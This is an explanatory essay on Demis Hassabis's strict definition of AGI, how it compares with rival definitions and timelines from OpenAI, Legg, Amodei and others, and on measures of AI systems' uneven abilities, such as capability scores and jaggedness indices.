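# Demis Hassabis's definition of AGI and his argument from uneven AI abilities

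## What Hassabis means by AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical form of AI that could take up any intellectual task a person can, unlike a program that only plays chess or translates. Researchers have never agreed on how much a system must be able to do to qualify. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2010, uses a strict definition. He requires every cognitive ability that humans have, including the ability to invent new science, without odd weak spots. He argues that a system that wins medals at mathematics Olympiads but makes mistakes in simple arithmetic is therefore not yet general.

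Hassabis was a chess prodigy and video game designer before he turned to neuroscience. In a Stanford recording published by McDowell (2026), the host Jennifer Aaker recalls the main result of his doctoral research, which was that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, lost the ability to picture new scenes as well as to recall old ones. In 2024 he and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that by September 2026 Hassabis was chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

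Hassabis planned to build AGI from the start. The business plan he took to investors in 2010 had two steps, to solve intelligence and then to use it to solve everything else. He told the Stanford audience that solving intelligence meant building AGI. He and his rivals now pursue it mainly through foundation models, which are very large neural networks that developers train on huge amounts of varied text, images and other data, and then adapt to many tasks. Chatbots such as Google's Gemini run on them.

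### The definition he gave at Davos

Hassabis gave his fullest definition of AGI in January 2026, in an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz at Davos. Kantrowitz's *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy* quotes his definition as "a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can", and Hassabis added that he meant all of them. Kantrowitz had asked him about the view of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AGI is poorly defined and that everyone might as well agree the field has already passed it. Hassabis flatly rejected this and said that nobody should turn AGI into a marketing term.

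Most of his answer concerned creativity. The system must be able to come up with an important conjecture or a new theory of physics, as Einstein did with general relativity. Solving an equation or proving somebody else's conjecture is not enough. Hassabis said that even AlphaFold does not meet this standard, since biologists had already posed the problem of protein folding. He applied the same standard to art, where the system would have to create a new genre, as Picasso or Mozart did, rather than a pastiche of known styles.

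Hassabis called learning "almost a defining feature" of AGI. He told Kantrowitz that the word "general" refers to general learning, the ability to acquire new knowledge in any domain. He is less strict about how engineers build AGI. Asked whether a model with a lot of hard-coded machinery could ever qualify, he first said no, then said it depends on how much is hard-coded. He likes hybrid systems and gave the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which combines neural networks with a conventional search through possible moves.

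Hassabis said an AGI would also need "physical intelligence". Humans play sports and control their limbs with great skill, and he pointed to the elite athletes in Davos that week as examples. He thought robotics was still a long way from matching this.

Kantrowitz objected that a system able to do all this would be a superintelligence. Hassabis disagreed, because Einstein and Feynman produced their theories with human brains, so a machine that did the same would only match human ability. He reserves the term "superintelligence" for abilities that no human mind can have, such as thinking in 14 dimensions.

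### Why the brain sets the standard

On 17 February 2026, Hassabis explained his choice of standard at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bengaluru. According to IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026), he called the brain the only known existence proof of general intelligence, perhaps in the universe. The phrase comes from mathematics, where an existence proof shows that there is at least one object of a certain kind. The human brain shows that a physical system can be generally intelligent. It is also the only case available to study, which is partly why Hassabis went into neuroscience.

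Hassabis then argues that if the brain is the one known example of generality, anyone testing a machine for generality should test it against everything the brain can do. This is a good argument that matching the full human range is *enough*, because if a machine matched people at every cognitive task, it would be hard to say what further generality it lacked.

Hassabis's argument from the human brain gives weaker support for treating the full range of human abilities as *necessary* for AGI. We can't tell from one example which of its features make it general. People may be general because they learn flexibly, and the ability to compose symphonies may be an extra that a few of them have. Someone could therefore accept everything Hassabis says about the brain and still set a lower standard for AGI.

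A story Hassabis told at Stanford gives the intuition behind his view. As a student in the 1990s, he followed the chess matches between Garry Kasparov and IBM's computer Deep Blue. Kasparov impressed him more than the machine, which could only play chess, because Kasparov could compete with it and also speak five languages, engage in politics and drive a car. Hassabis concluded that Deep Blue was missing something, however well it played.

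### The abilities he calls missing

Hassabis compares current AI systems with the brain and finds several gaps. He has named roughly the same gaps in most of his interviews since early 2025.

The gap he discusses most is continual learning, in which a system changes as it learns from experience after release. Mathrubhumi's *Hassabis cited opportunities for AI to advance science* (2026) quotes him as saying at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that developers train today's systems and then put them out into the world "kind of frozen". A good assistant, by contrast, would come to understand the person it works for. Shortly before the Davos interview, Google had released a first attempt at this called Personal Intelligence, which Hassabis described as baby steps. He wants the model itself to change over time, which goes deeper than giving it a user's data, and he said that nobody had solved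 this problem. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned games from scratch by playing against itself, but he was unsure whether the method would work in the real world, which is much messier than games.

Memory is a closely related complaint. Kantrowitz pointed out that a model can search the web and use what it finds, but it will not remember what it learned. At any moment it can work only with what is in its context window, the limited amount of text and other input it can take in at once. Hassabis would like longer windows, or better, more efficient ones that keep the important things and drop the rest, as he says the brain does.

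Hassabis used a university degree as his example of long-term planning. People can easily plan to study for four years so that they will have a better job in ten, whereas AI systems can plan only over short periods. Hassabis thinks the remedy involves world models, which are systems that represent how objects move and what causes what, so that a robot could simulate many courses of action before choosing one. He regards DeepMind's video generator Veo as an early step, because a program that produces a realistic scene of flowing liquid must have learned something about how liquids behave.

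Consistency means having no glaring weak areas. The Tribune's *Today's AI cannot make long term coherent plans* (2026) quotes Hassabis in New Delhi describing current systems as "jagged intelligences", good at some things and poor at others, "including sometimes the same things". His standard example is a system that wins Olympiad medals but makes mistakes in elementary mathematics when the question is reworded. NDTV's *AI Can Win Math Gold But Miss Easy Sums* lists consistency, continual learning and long-term planning as the three gaps he named at the summit.

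At Bengaluru he also named true creativity. An example he used in January 2025 shows what he means. He asked whether a program that can play Go at the level of a world champion could have invented the game.

At Davos Hassabis said that to close these gaps, AGI may need "one or two more big breakthroughs", along the lines of continual learning, better memory, more efficient context windows, and long-term reasoning and planning. He said it remained to be seen whether enlarging and refining existing methods would be enough, and he favored the view that new ideas are needed only "if you were to push me". He was certain that foundation models will be a key component of the final system, and for him the only open question is whether they will be all of it. He disagrees with Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who, by Hassabis's account, thinks foundation models are a dead end.

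Panda (2026), in *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, reports the view Hassabis gave in New Delhi that the route to AGI combines the broad knowledge of foundation models with the planning and reasoning of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial, error and reward. AlphaGo used a similar combination.

Hassabis names five gaps but expects one or two breakthroughs. Both can be right if a single breakthrough closes several gaps, which is plausible for memory and continual learning, or if ordinary progress closes the others. But the breakthroughs he listed at Davos do not include consistency or creativity, and he did not explain there what would supply them. Some of these problems are also old, since researchers were publishing on planning at several levels of detail in the early 1990s.

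He grew more confident as 2026 went on. In May, Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) linked his shortening forecast to a growing belief that the industry had found the right technical path. The same week, he told the Stanford audience that several things he had expected later had already arrived, and that the leading laboratories could see what remained. Neither remark rules out the need for the one or two breakthroughs, but both make them sound less like obstacles.

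### Has the definition ever changed?

Varun Mayya, the moderator at Bengaluru, admitted that his idea of AGI kept changing as the models improved, and asked Hassabis what would convince him. Hassabis replied, "My definition of AGI has never changed," and said he had used it since he began this work 20 to 30 years ago.

His statements from 2025 and 2026 mostly support his claim. In January 2025 he said that an AGI should show "consistent, robust behavior across the board for all cognitive tasks", and that inventing new scientific hypotheses had always been one of his benchmarks. At Davos a year later he set the standard as every cognitive capability that humans have, and at Bengaluru he used nearly the same words and added a test in which a system would have to rediscover general relativity. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why AI Still Cannot Match the Human Brain* summarises what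 he said in New Delhi as the full spectrum of human cognitive abilities, including creativity, long-term strategic thinking, adaptability and reliability. In his formal keynote there, which Digital Watch's *Keynote-Demis Hassabis* (2026) transcribes, he said that AGI was on the horizon but did not define it.

The latest version of the definition dates from 16 September 2026, when Google DeepMind opened the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI and its consequences. Hassabis wrote the launch essay with Shane Legg, DeepMind's co-founder and chief AGI scientist, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive. Constantin reports that they define AGI as a system that shows all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. This is nearly identical to Hassabis's own wording, and Legg signed it although he also uses a lower bar, which he calls minimal AGI. The essay is weaker evidence of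 Hassabis's personal view than an interview is, since three people had to agree on the wording. The institute also tells readers not to take its pieces as Google's official view. Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, quotes the three as expecting that researchers at Google and elsewhere "will not always agree" and will probably change their minds.

So the central sentence of Hassabis's definition stayed consistent for about twenty months. It is harder to check whether he defined AGI the same way in the two or three decades before that. The Kasparov story and the 2010 plan both fit the definition, but his accounts of them date from 2026.

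His account of how far the machines fall short did change. In January 2025 he listed reasoning, without qualification, among the missing abilities. A year later he asked for better *long-term* reasoning, which suggests that he thought the models had improved. In Bengaluru he said that there were "quite a lot of things missing". Seven months after that, he and his co-authors acknowledged that current models still fail at some basic tasks, and wrote that they "expect those gaps to be closed soon". As Constantin presents the sentence, "those gaps" are the failures at basic tasks, so it does not predict that a machine will soon produce a new theory of physics or meet his whole definition.

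Hassabis's accounts of AGI have one real inconsistency, which is whether it requires physical skill. At Davos he included physical skill in the standard and said that an AGI would have to do "all of those things". It does not appear in the definition he gave at Bengaluru a month later, in the summary of his New Delhi remarks or in the essay's formula as Constantin reports it. "Cognitive" does not ordinarily cover a tennis serve, and at Davos he introduced physical intelligence as an addition, though a generous reader could reconcile the versions by counting athletic skill as a capability of the brain, since brains control bodies. If robotics counts, a system that reasoned, planned and invented as well as any scientist would still fall short of AGI until somebody gave it a capable body.

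It is also unclear which humans set the standard. Hassabis's examples of creativity are Einstein, Feynman, Ramanujan, Picasso and Mozart, and his examples of physical skill are professional athletes. When Kantrowitz suggested that a machine with all these talents would be superintelligent, Hassabis answered that individual humans had managed these feats. But no one person has ever managed all of them. Such a machine would outclass every human who has ever lived, and Hassabis would still say that it had only reached the human level. Kasparov is a different sort of example, because apart from his chess, Hassabis mostly admired him for a kind of breadth that many people have.

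He might reply that he means the brain's architecture. Einstein and Mozart had the same kind of brain as everyone else, so their work shows what that kind of brain can do. At Davos, Hassabis asked only for a system that can "potentially" do such things across all domains. On this reading, the definition concerns what a system could learn to do, so the system need not have every talent at once. This would fit his remark that general means general learning. It would also make AGI harder to recognise, because most people with the same architecture never produce anything like the theory of relativity, and nobody concludes from this that their intelligence is not general.

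## Rival definitions and the dates attached to them

Others in the field define AGI differently. In September 2026, two prominent executives announced that it had arrived, while Hassabis still put it years away. His strict definition explains part of that disagreement, but less than it first seems to.

### OpenAI's economic definition

OpenAI defines AGI by the work it can do. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, quotes the goal in the company's charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." One argument for this definition is that much of what people hope for or fear from AGI, such as faster growth or mass unemployment, depends on whether machines do paid work better than people, not on whether they can also compose like Mozart. Economists could also, in principle, check occupation by occupation whether a system meets the definition,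 and the word "most" allows for some weak spots.

OpenAI's leaders have been less precise about when a machine counts as AGI. In late 2025, Sam Altman suggested that the field had already passed AGI. Yet in July 2026 he said that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6 was near the threshold, according to 龙 in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. These remarks are hard to reconcile unless the first was a proposal to stop arguing about the word.

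On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that when a reporter asked if this was a formal declaration, Brockman said AGI no longer triggers anything in a contract, as it once did in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and is now a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

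Fried's list of OpenAI's evidence includes demonstrations in which Astra laid out a circuit board, drafted a tax return from a wage form and built a 3D game while it handled other tasks. The model also helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. But a list of demonstrations does not establish that a system beats people at *most* valuable work, an objection Shane Legg made to the Financial Times. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), he called it premature to say that AGI had arrived and thought Astra fell short even of OpenAI's own definition. If he is right, he and Brockman disagree about what Astra can do, and agreeing on a definition would not settle that disagreement.

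Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also took Astra as proof that AGI had arrived. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports his declaration, and TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that it was his second of the year. In March he had pointed to the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw and said that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia. On an earnings call in August he called the milestone senseless. He said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, and that what mattered was that AI was productive and profitable. "AGI for certain tasks" drops the requirement of generality, the part of the term that Hassabis cares about most, though a customer may well agree with Huang.

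### Lower bars

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, dates AGI earlier than Brockman does. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that it was already here. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser describes Agüera y Arcas's argument that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Predicting the next word of any text takes a lot of knowledge about the world, so Agüera y Arcas thinks a machine that masters language can do an open-ended range of other tasks.

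That same year, researchers at Google DeepMind, including Legg, proposed replacing the single threshold with a scale. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Fiedel et al., 2023) grades systems by how well they perform compared with people, and separately by whether they do so on one task or on a wide range of non-physical ones. A "competent" system matches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" one the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper rates the chatbots of 2023 as "emerging" AGI, the lowest grade above no AI. On this scale, Hassabis's examples rank above virtuoso, since Einstein was far beyond the 99th percentile of physicists.

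Legg sets a much lower bar with minimal AGI, which he defines as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people can typically do. Its advantage over Hassabis's definition is that an ordinary adult would meet it. People consider one another generally intelligent without requiring a new theory of physics, and Legg applies the same standard to machines. 凤凰网科技 reports that in September he stood by his earlier forecast of a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports that on 25 November he put the chance before 2028 at over 50%, with 65% as a provisional estimate.

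Dario Amodei, who runs the rival laboratory Anthropic, has spoken of AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks". Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* relays a report that Amodei, speaking at Davos in January 2025, expected it within two to three years, or between January 2027 and January 2028. His bar is higher than Legg's in requiring the machine to beat nearly everyone rather than match what most people can do, but the second "almost" lowers it by allowing exceptions on some tasks. Hassabis allows no exceptions, so a machine with a few strange weaknesses might meet Amodei's definition and still fail Hassabis's test.

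### LeCun's objection to the word "general"

In a December 2025 podcast interview, Yann LeCun said that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because human intelligence, the usual model for it, is itself highly specialized. He argued that people believe their intelligence is general only because they cannot imagine the problems they are unable to think about.

Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with *universal* intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree, which follows from the "no free lunch" theorem that no learning method beats all the others when averaged over every possible problem. But he argued that a system is general if its architecture could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He had in mind the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer that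 can run any program. As evidence, he pointed out that people invented things such as chess and passenger jets with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

LeCun answered with a calculation. The optic nerve has about a million fibers. If each is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible patterns, and if a visual task assigns a yes or no to each pattern, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible tasks. A brain with 10^14 connections, each described by 32 bits, takes 3.2 × 10^15 bits to specify, so all possible brains together could perform at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) of those tasks, a vanishingly small share.

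The arithmetic is correct, but the same argument would count against any computer that fits in the universe, since it too would fail at nearly all of those tasks. Almost all of them are arbitrary lists of answers with no pattern, which nobody would ever want to learn. LeCun himself said the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, and the two men's views of the facts are close.

The more serious problem for Hassabis in this exchange is that his reply described AI foundation models, as well as brains, as approximate Turing machines. He told McDowell's Stanford audience something similar in May, when he called AI a fully general technology that one can think of as a Turing machine. If being able to learn anything in principle were enough, current models would arguably have the same claim to generality as people, and Agüera y Arcas would be right. Hassabis must therefore base his case on whether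 a system performs consistently, keeps learning and invents in practice.

### What each side stands to gain

Hassabis complained about hype long before Astra. Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, described him as quick to call out people who oversold AI for business reasons. At Davos a year later, he objected to AGI as a marketing term and questioned OpenAI's interest in advertising, asking why a company would bother with ads if it thought AGI was close. At Stanford, he suggested that some of his peers' messaging had ulterior motives, such as raising money.

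The charge has some merit. OpenAI sells Astra to businesses, and once AGI no longer triggered terms in the Microsoft agreement, OpenAI could announce it with fewer consequences. Siegler concluded that Brockman was in effect treating AGI as a marketing term. Huang praised a model that OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and mentioned that another 400,000 were coming.

Hassabis has interests too. If AGI has not arrived, no competitor has reached it first, which suits a laboratory whose rival has just claimed to have done so. Google can also wait for AGI, because it has large existing businesses to put AI into, and Hassabis told Kantrowitz that his job was to make sure "we win either way". Predicting that AGI will come soon also helps him, because he runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, according to 澎湃新闻's *从"三到五年"到"两到三年"，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现*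 (2026). The test he applied to OpenAI's advertising would be awkward for Google, which earns most of its money from ads.

Given these motives, a bare statement that AGI has or has not arrived is weak evidence, whoever makes it, though the motives do not show who is right. A forecast that changes while the forecaster's employer and stated definition stay the same is more informative.

### Hassabis's forecasts by date

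Hassabis's forecasts have not always moved in one direction. In May 2023 he said that human-level AI could be "just a few years" away (Bove, 2023, *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*). He was describing a possibility, so this does not strictly conflict with the longer range he gave at Davos. The figures for 2026 are easier to compare.

| When he spoke | What he said | Calendar years |
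|---|---|---|
| January 2026, Davos | Five to ten years | Early 2031 to early 2036 |
| April 2026, interview | Very likely within five years | By spring 2031 |
| May 2026, Stanford | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026, Wall Street Journal | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

The automatic transcript for the Stanford entry has "20, 30 plus or minus a year". Hassabis had just said that AGI was "only a few years away", so he must have meant the year 2030 rather than twenty or thirty years. 澎湃新闻 gives the Stanford figure as three to five years, which is a fair conversion of 2030 but not the wording in the transcript.

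Press reports disagree about Hassabis's AGI estimate at the start of 2026. According to Kanchwala's summary, the Wall Street Journal profile says he shortened it from three to five years, earlier in 2026, to two to three. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, also dates the three-to-five-year figure to the beginning of the year. Kanchwala notes that other outlets reported longer ranges from Davos and from the India AI Impact Summit in February. In the published Davos interview, Hassabis himself says five to ten years, so that is the better starting point, and "three to five" probably describes what he was saying by spring. The Davos figure was also somewhat imprecise, since later in the same conversation, when discussing how soon AI would transform the world, he asked, "Is it two years or five years?" and said that it was very soon either way.

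### How much the definition moves the date

Between January and October, the earliest date in Hassabis's range moved from early 2031 to late 2028, about two years and three months earlier. The latest date moved more than six years earlier. If his expected dates had stayed the same, the nine months that passed would have changed "five to ten years" only to about "four to nine", so he had come to expect faster progress.

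His stated definition hardly changed in that time. 澎湃新闻 reports that in October he still defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026) adds that he still wanted consistent thinking and original ideas, which he thought current models lacked. At Stanford he had said he was growing more confident partly because AI agents and their use of software tools had become useful that year.

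Hassabis's estimate of five to ten years at Davos was for a standard that included physical intelligence, which his later definitions left out. That change might explain some of the drop in his estimate. It probably doesn't explain most of it, because the reports from India of a longer range date from February, when he was already describing AGI in purely cognitive terms.

Legg is the best comparison because he works at the same laboratory, presumably sees much of the same unpublished research, and uses a lower bar. In September he still gave even odds of minimal AGI by 2028. If he meant the start of 2028, Hassabis's October range for full AGI begins less than a year after that date and ends less than two years after it. In January, Hassabis's range was 2031 to 2036, roughly three to eight years after the date in the same forecast by Legg. Legg's November estimate puts the even-odds date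 somewhat earlier, before the end of 2027. Even if that date were the day he spoke, Hassabis's October range would end less than three years later.

So by the autumn, the same two definitions produced a much smaller difference in dates. This makes sense if a definition determines how far a system has to go, while beliefs about progress determine how fast it is expected to get there. If one definition would take six years longer to meet than another, tripling the speed of progress cuts that gap to two years. Hassabis's strict definition may have added several years to his date in January, but perhaps only one or two by October.

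This is a rough estimate, since it compares two people and Hassabis attaches no probability to his range. It is consistent with Legg's statement in a Google DeepMind podcast in December 2025 that he expected full AGI, with the whole range of human cognition, to come some years after the minimal kind. The definition matters far more in Hassabis's disagreement with Agüera y Arcas. They work for the same parent company and can look at the same models, yet Agüera y Arcas dates AGI to the first language models and Hassabis dates it to 2028 or 2029.

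Forecasters outside the laboratories gave much later dates for a standard that is in some ways easier than Hassabis's. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with strong forecasting records, asked a panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median answer of 2050 from the experts and 2047 from the superforecasters, assuming that such AI arrives this century. "Every" makes the standard demanding, but the 90th percentile is well below Einstein, and the question excluded physical work. Hassabis gave a date of 2030 that same spring. If stricter standards explained the later dates, his would have been the later one, so the gap of about twenty years must come mostly from different beliefs about how fast AI will improve.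 The panel answered before the autumn's releases and results.

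## Does uneven ability rule out general intelligence?

Whether AGI has arrived depends partly on how to judge a system that is brilliant at some things and poor at others. Hassabis thinks such a system cannot be general, and he usually argues this with an example from mathematics.

### The Olympiad argument

His argument runs as follows:

1. In 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students.
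2. The same systems fail elementary problems when someone poses them in a certain way.
3. A general intelligence would not do this.
4. Therefore these systems are not generally intelligent.

The Hans India's *Google DeepMind CEO* reports that Hassabis applied this to Google's own Gemini model with Deep Think reasoning mode, which won gold but could still make mistakes in high-school mathematics or fail at simple games. In an interview that Versolexis' *The Future of Intelligence* transcribes, he also said that chatbots make trivial mistakes on logic problems and cannot play a decent game of chess.

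According to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, the medal-winning systems from Google, OpenAI and the startup Harmonic each got full marks on five of the six Olympiad problems and no marks on the sixth, a score of 83%. The five were easy to medium by Olympiad standards, and the sixth was extremely hard.

It is less certain that the *same* systems fail easy problems. Google commissioned Epoch AI, a research group that kept editorial control, to test the public version of Deep Think. That version was a variant of the gold-medal model and reached only bronze level in Google's own tests. One question, from a set of grade-school word problems, was how many trucks are needed to deliver 80 flagstones weighing 75 pounds each if a truck can carry 2,000 pounds. The stones weigh 6,000 pounds in total, which equals three full loads. But the stones must stay whole, so each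 truck can carry at most 26, and three trucks can carry only 78. Deep Think's answer was three trucks, when the delivery needs four.

Epoch AI also gave Deep Think two harder Olympiad problems from 2024, ten times each, and it never solved either. One was to find how many attempts a snail needs to cross a board of hidden monsters. Deep Think gave the right number in four of its ten runs, but its reasoning was completely wrong in all four. A test that checked only final answers would have marked those runs correct.

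### Two faults under one name

Hassabis calls this pattern jagged intelligence, and the phrase covers two faults. A system may be much better at some tasks than others, as when it writes good proofs but plays poor chess. It may also be unreliable at a single task, as when it solves a problem in one wording but not in another.

A machine that completely lacks one human cognitive ability does not meet Hassabis's definition of AGI, though this matters only to people who accept the definition. A system that usually gets arithmetic right can do arithmetic in the ordinary sense, so Hassabis's demand for consistency adds a requirement to his definition. Unreliability is also a more interesting criticism, because a system that fails when a problem is reworded may have solved the original for the wrong reason, perhaps because it had seen many similar problems in training.

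Hassabis did not coin the word "jagged". *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) credits it to Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who studied office workers using AI in 2023 and found that how hard a task seems to people does not predict whether AI can do it. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, popularized the phrase "jagged intelligence" in 2024. The observation itself is older. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that machines needed far less computation for high-level reasoning than for basic perception.

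### Letting experts look for flaws

Hassabis has proposed a practical test for both faults. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, recorded in July 2025, he suggests first trying a system on tens of thousands of cognitive tasks that people can do. A few hundred of the world's top experts, such as the mathematician Terence Tao, would then have a month or two to look for an obvious flaw. If they found none, he would be fairly confident that the system was fully general. In the podcast covered by The Hans India, he complained that an average person could still find a trivial flaw too easily in the models of 2025, so they were nowhere near passing this test.

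The long list of tasks would mainly show gaps between abilities. The experts are there to catch unreliability, because they can reword questions and follow up on odd answers. A fixed list is less suited to this because developers can train a model on it.

Fridman doubted that the experts would judge the system fairly. He expected them to take its achievements for granted within weeks and criticize whatever it did badly, and he pointed out that people have obvious limits too. Hassabis agreed that he would also look for a striking achievement, but he still wanted the search for weaknesses.

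The test needs a human control group. If several hundred psychologists spent two months examining Terence Tao, they would surely find flaws in his memory, his attention or his judgment of odds. A fairer version would measure whether experts find worse flaws in the machine than in a capable person, and whether they find them faster.

### How researchers measure unevenness

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to put a number on generality. It defines AGI as AI with at least the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. This is a lower bar than Hassabis's because it requires the abilities such adults commonly have, not the combined talents of the best of them. The scoring follows the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of intelligence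 tests. A model gets up to ten points in each of ten areas, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Physical skills do not count.

*A Definition of AGI*, a paper from October 2025, scored GPT-4, a 2023 model, at 27% and GPT-5 at 57% across ten areas of ability. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. The zero supports Hassabis's complaint about continual learning. The full marks in mathematics seem to conflict with his remark, made after GPT-5 came out and reported in Analytics India Magazine's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis says calling AI PhD Intelligences is 'Nonsense'*, that chatbots still made simple mistakes in high-school mathematics and counting if the user posed the question in a certain way. The score and the remark can both be right, because a model can pass a test of ordinary problems and still fail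 unusual wordings of them. The ten-area score is good at detecting gaps between abilities, but it can easily miss unreliability within one.

*A Bad Definition of AGI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises a different problem. A real AGI might score below 100% because of a weak area that it makes up for with its strengths, as a forgetful person does by keeping a diary. Hendrycks and colleagues regard such workarounds as brittle. That seems right for bad workarounds, but if a system without lasting memory kept notes so good that its work never suffered, it would be hard to say how it fell short of general intelligence.

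A simple average has another weakness, since high scores can cancel out very low ones. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, therefore replaces the average with a generalized mean. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, the formula is

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. Lower values of p give more weight to low scores. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores, and at p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean. As p falls toward minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

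Suppose that one system scores 60 in all ten areas, while another scores 72.5 in eight of them and 10 in the other two.

| Measure | Ten scores of 60 | Eight of 72.5 and two of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average (p = 1) | 60 | 60 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 60 | About 49 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 60 | About 32 |
| Lowest score | 60 | 10 |

The choice of mean also affects which improvements look valuable. Developers could raise the uneven system's average to 62 by adding either 10 points in each weak area or 2.5 points in each strong one. Improving the weak areas would raise the geometric mean to about 56, compared with only about 50 for improving the strong ones.

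Fourati averages M_p over p from −1 to 1. By this measure, GPT-5 drops from 58% (a point above the published total) to 24%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%. These figures depend heavily on how Fourati treats zeros. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing them with 1% would raise it to about 39%, although a model that scores 1% for memory is hardly more useful than one that scores 0%.

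No experiment can determine the right value of p, because p expresses how much a weakness should count against a strength, which is what the two sides disagree about. Hassabis allows no weak areas, which amounts to judging a system by its lowest score.

Hassabis's laboratory is working on more detailed measurements. In March 2026, a group that included Legg divided general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026). They proposed giving each AI system a cognitive profile, which would compare its score on each faculty with human scores on the same tests. Many of the tests still had to be written, and Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public competition to build them.

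Morris and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, measure unevenness with a jaggedness index. For each task, they take the difference between the model's score and the human average, divide it by the standard deviation of the human scores, and cap the result at 3 in either direction. The index is the standard deviation of these results across tasks. In their example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics contest and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro was above the average on both, by 2.29 and 0.47, and its index was 0.91. Two tasks are far too few to show that models are becoming more even, and Morris and colleagues offer the figures only as an illustration. The mathematics baseline also came from experts, so the two results compare the model with different kinds of people.

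### Are the models of 2026 more reliable?

The flagstone mistake comes from a 2025 model, so it is weak evidence about models from late 2026. Hassabis evidently thought in September that some failures of this kind still occurred.

In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) describe a more recent failure. They asked leading models from late 2025 to build a web page for practicing chess positions in which White can checkmate in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code for the board and the draggable pieces but often supplied impossible positions. In one, Black was already in check although it was White's turn. The page had loaded a chess library that could have caught the error. A novice programmer might have struggled to make the pieces draggable but would have made sure the page worked for practicing chess.

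Mineault and colleagues admit that newer models may no longer have this particular fault. They argue that similar faults will remain, because developers train models on the products of human thinking, such as text and code, and much less on the thinking itself, including the habit of checking one's own work.

This claim could be impossible to refute. If every repaired failure counts as just a patch, no amount of progress would show that the underlying problem had gone. Testing the claim requires a measure that does not depend on any one example, and Mineault and colleagues provide one based on how success at software tasks falls as the tasks get longer.

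If a model completes each step of an n-step task with probability p, its chance of finishing the whole task is p^n. If such a model finished 80% of one-hour tasks, it would finish half of the tasks that take about three hours. With the same success rate on one-hour tasks, models from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos would do somewhat better, finishing half of the tasks that take about five hours. People would finish half of the tasks that take about 25 hours. Mineault and colleagues think that people hold up better on long tasks because they notice their mistakes and recover from them.

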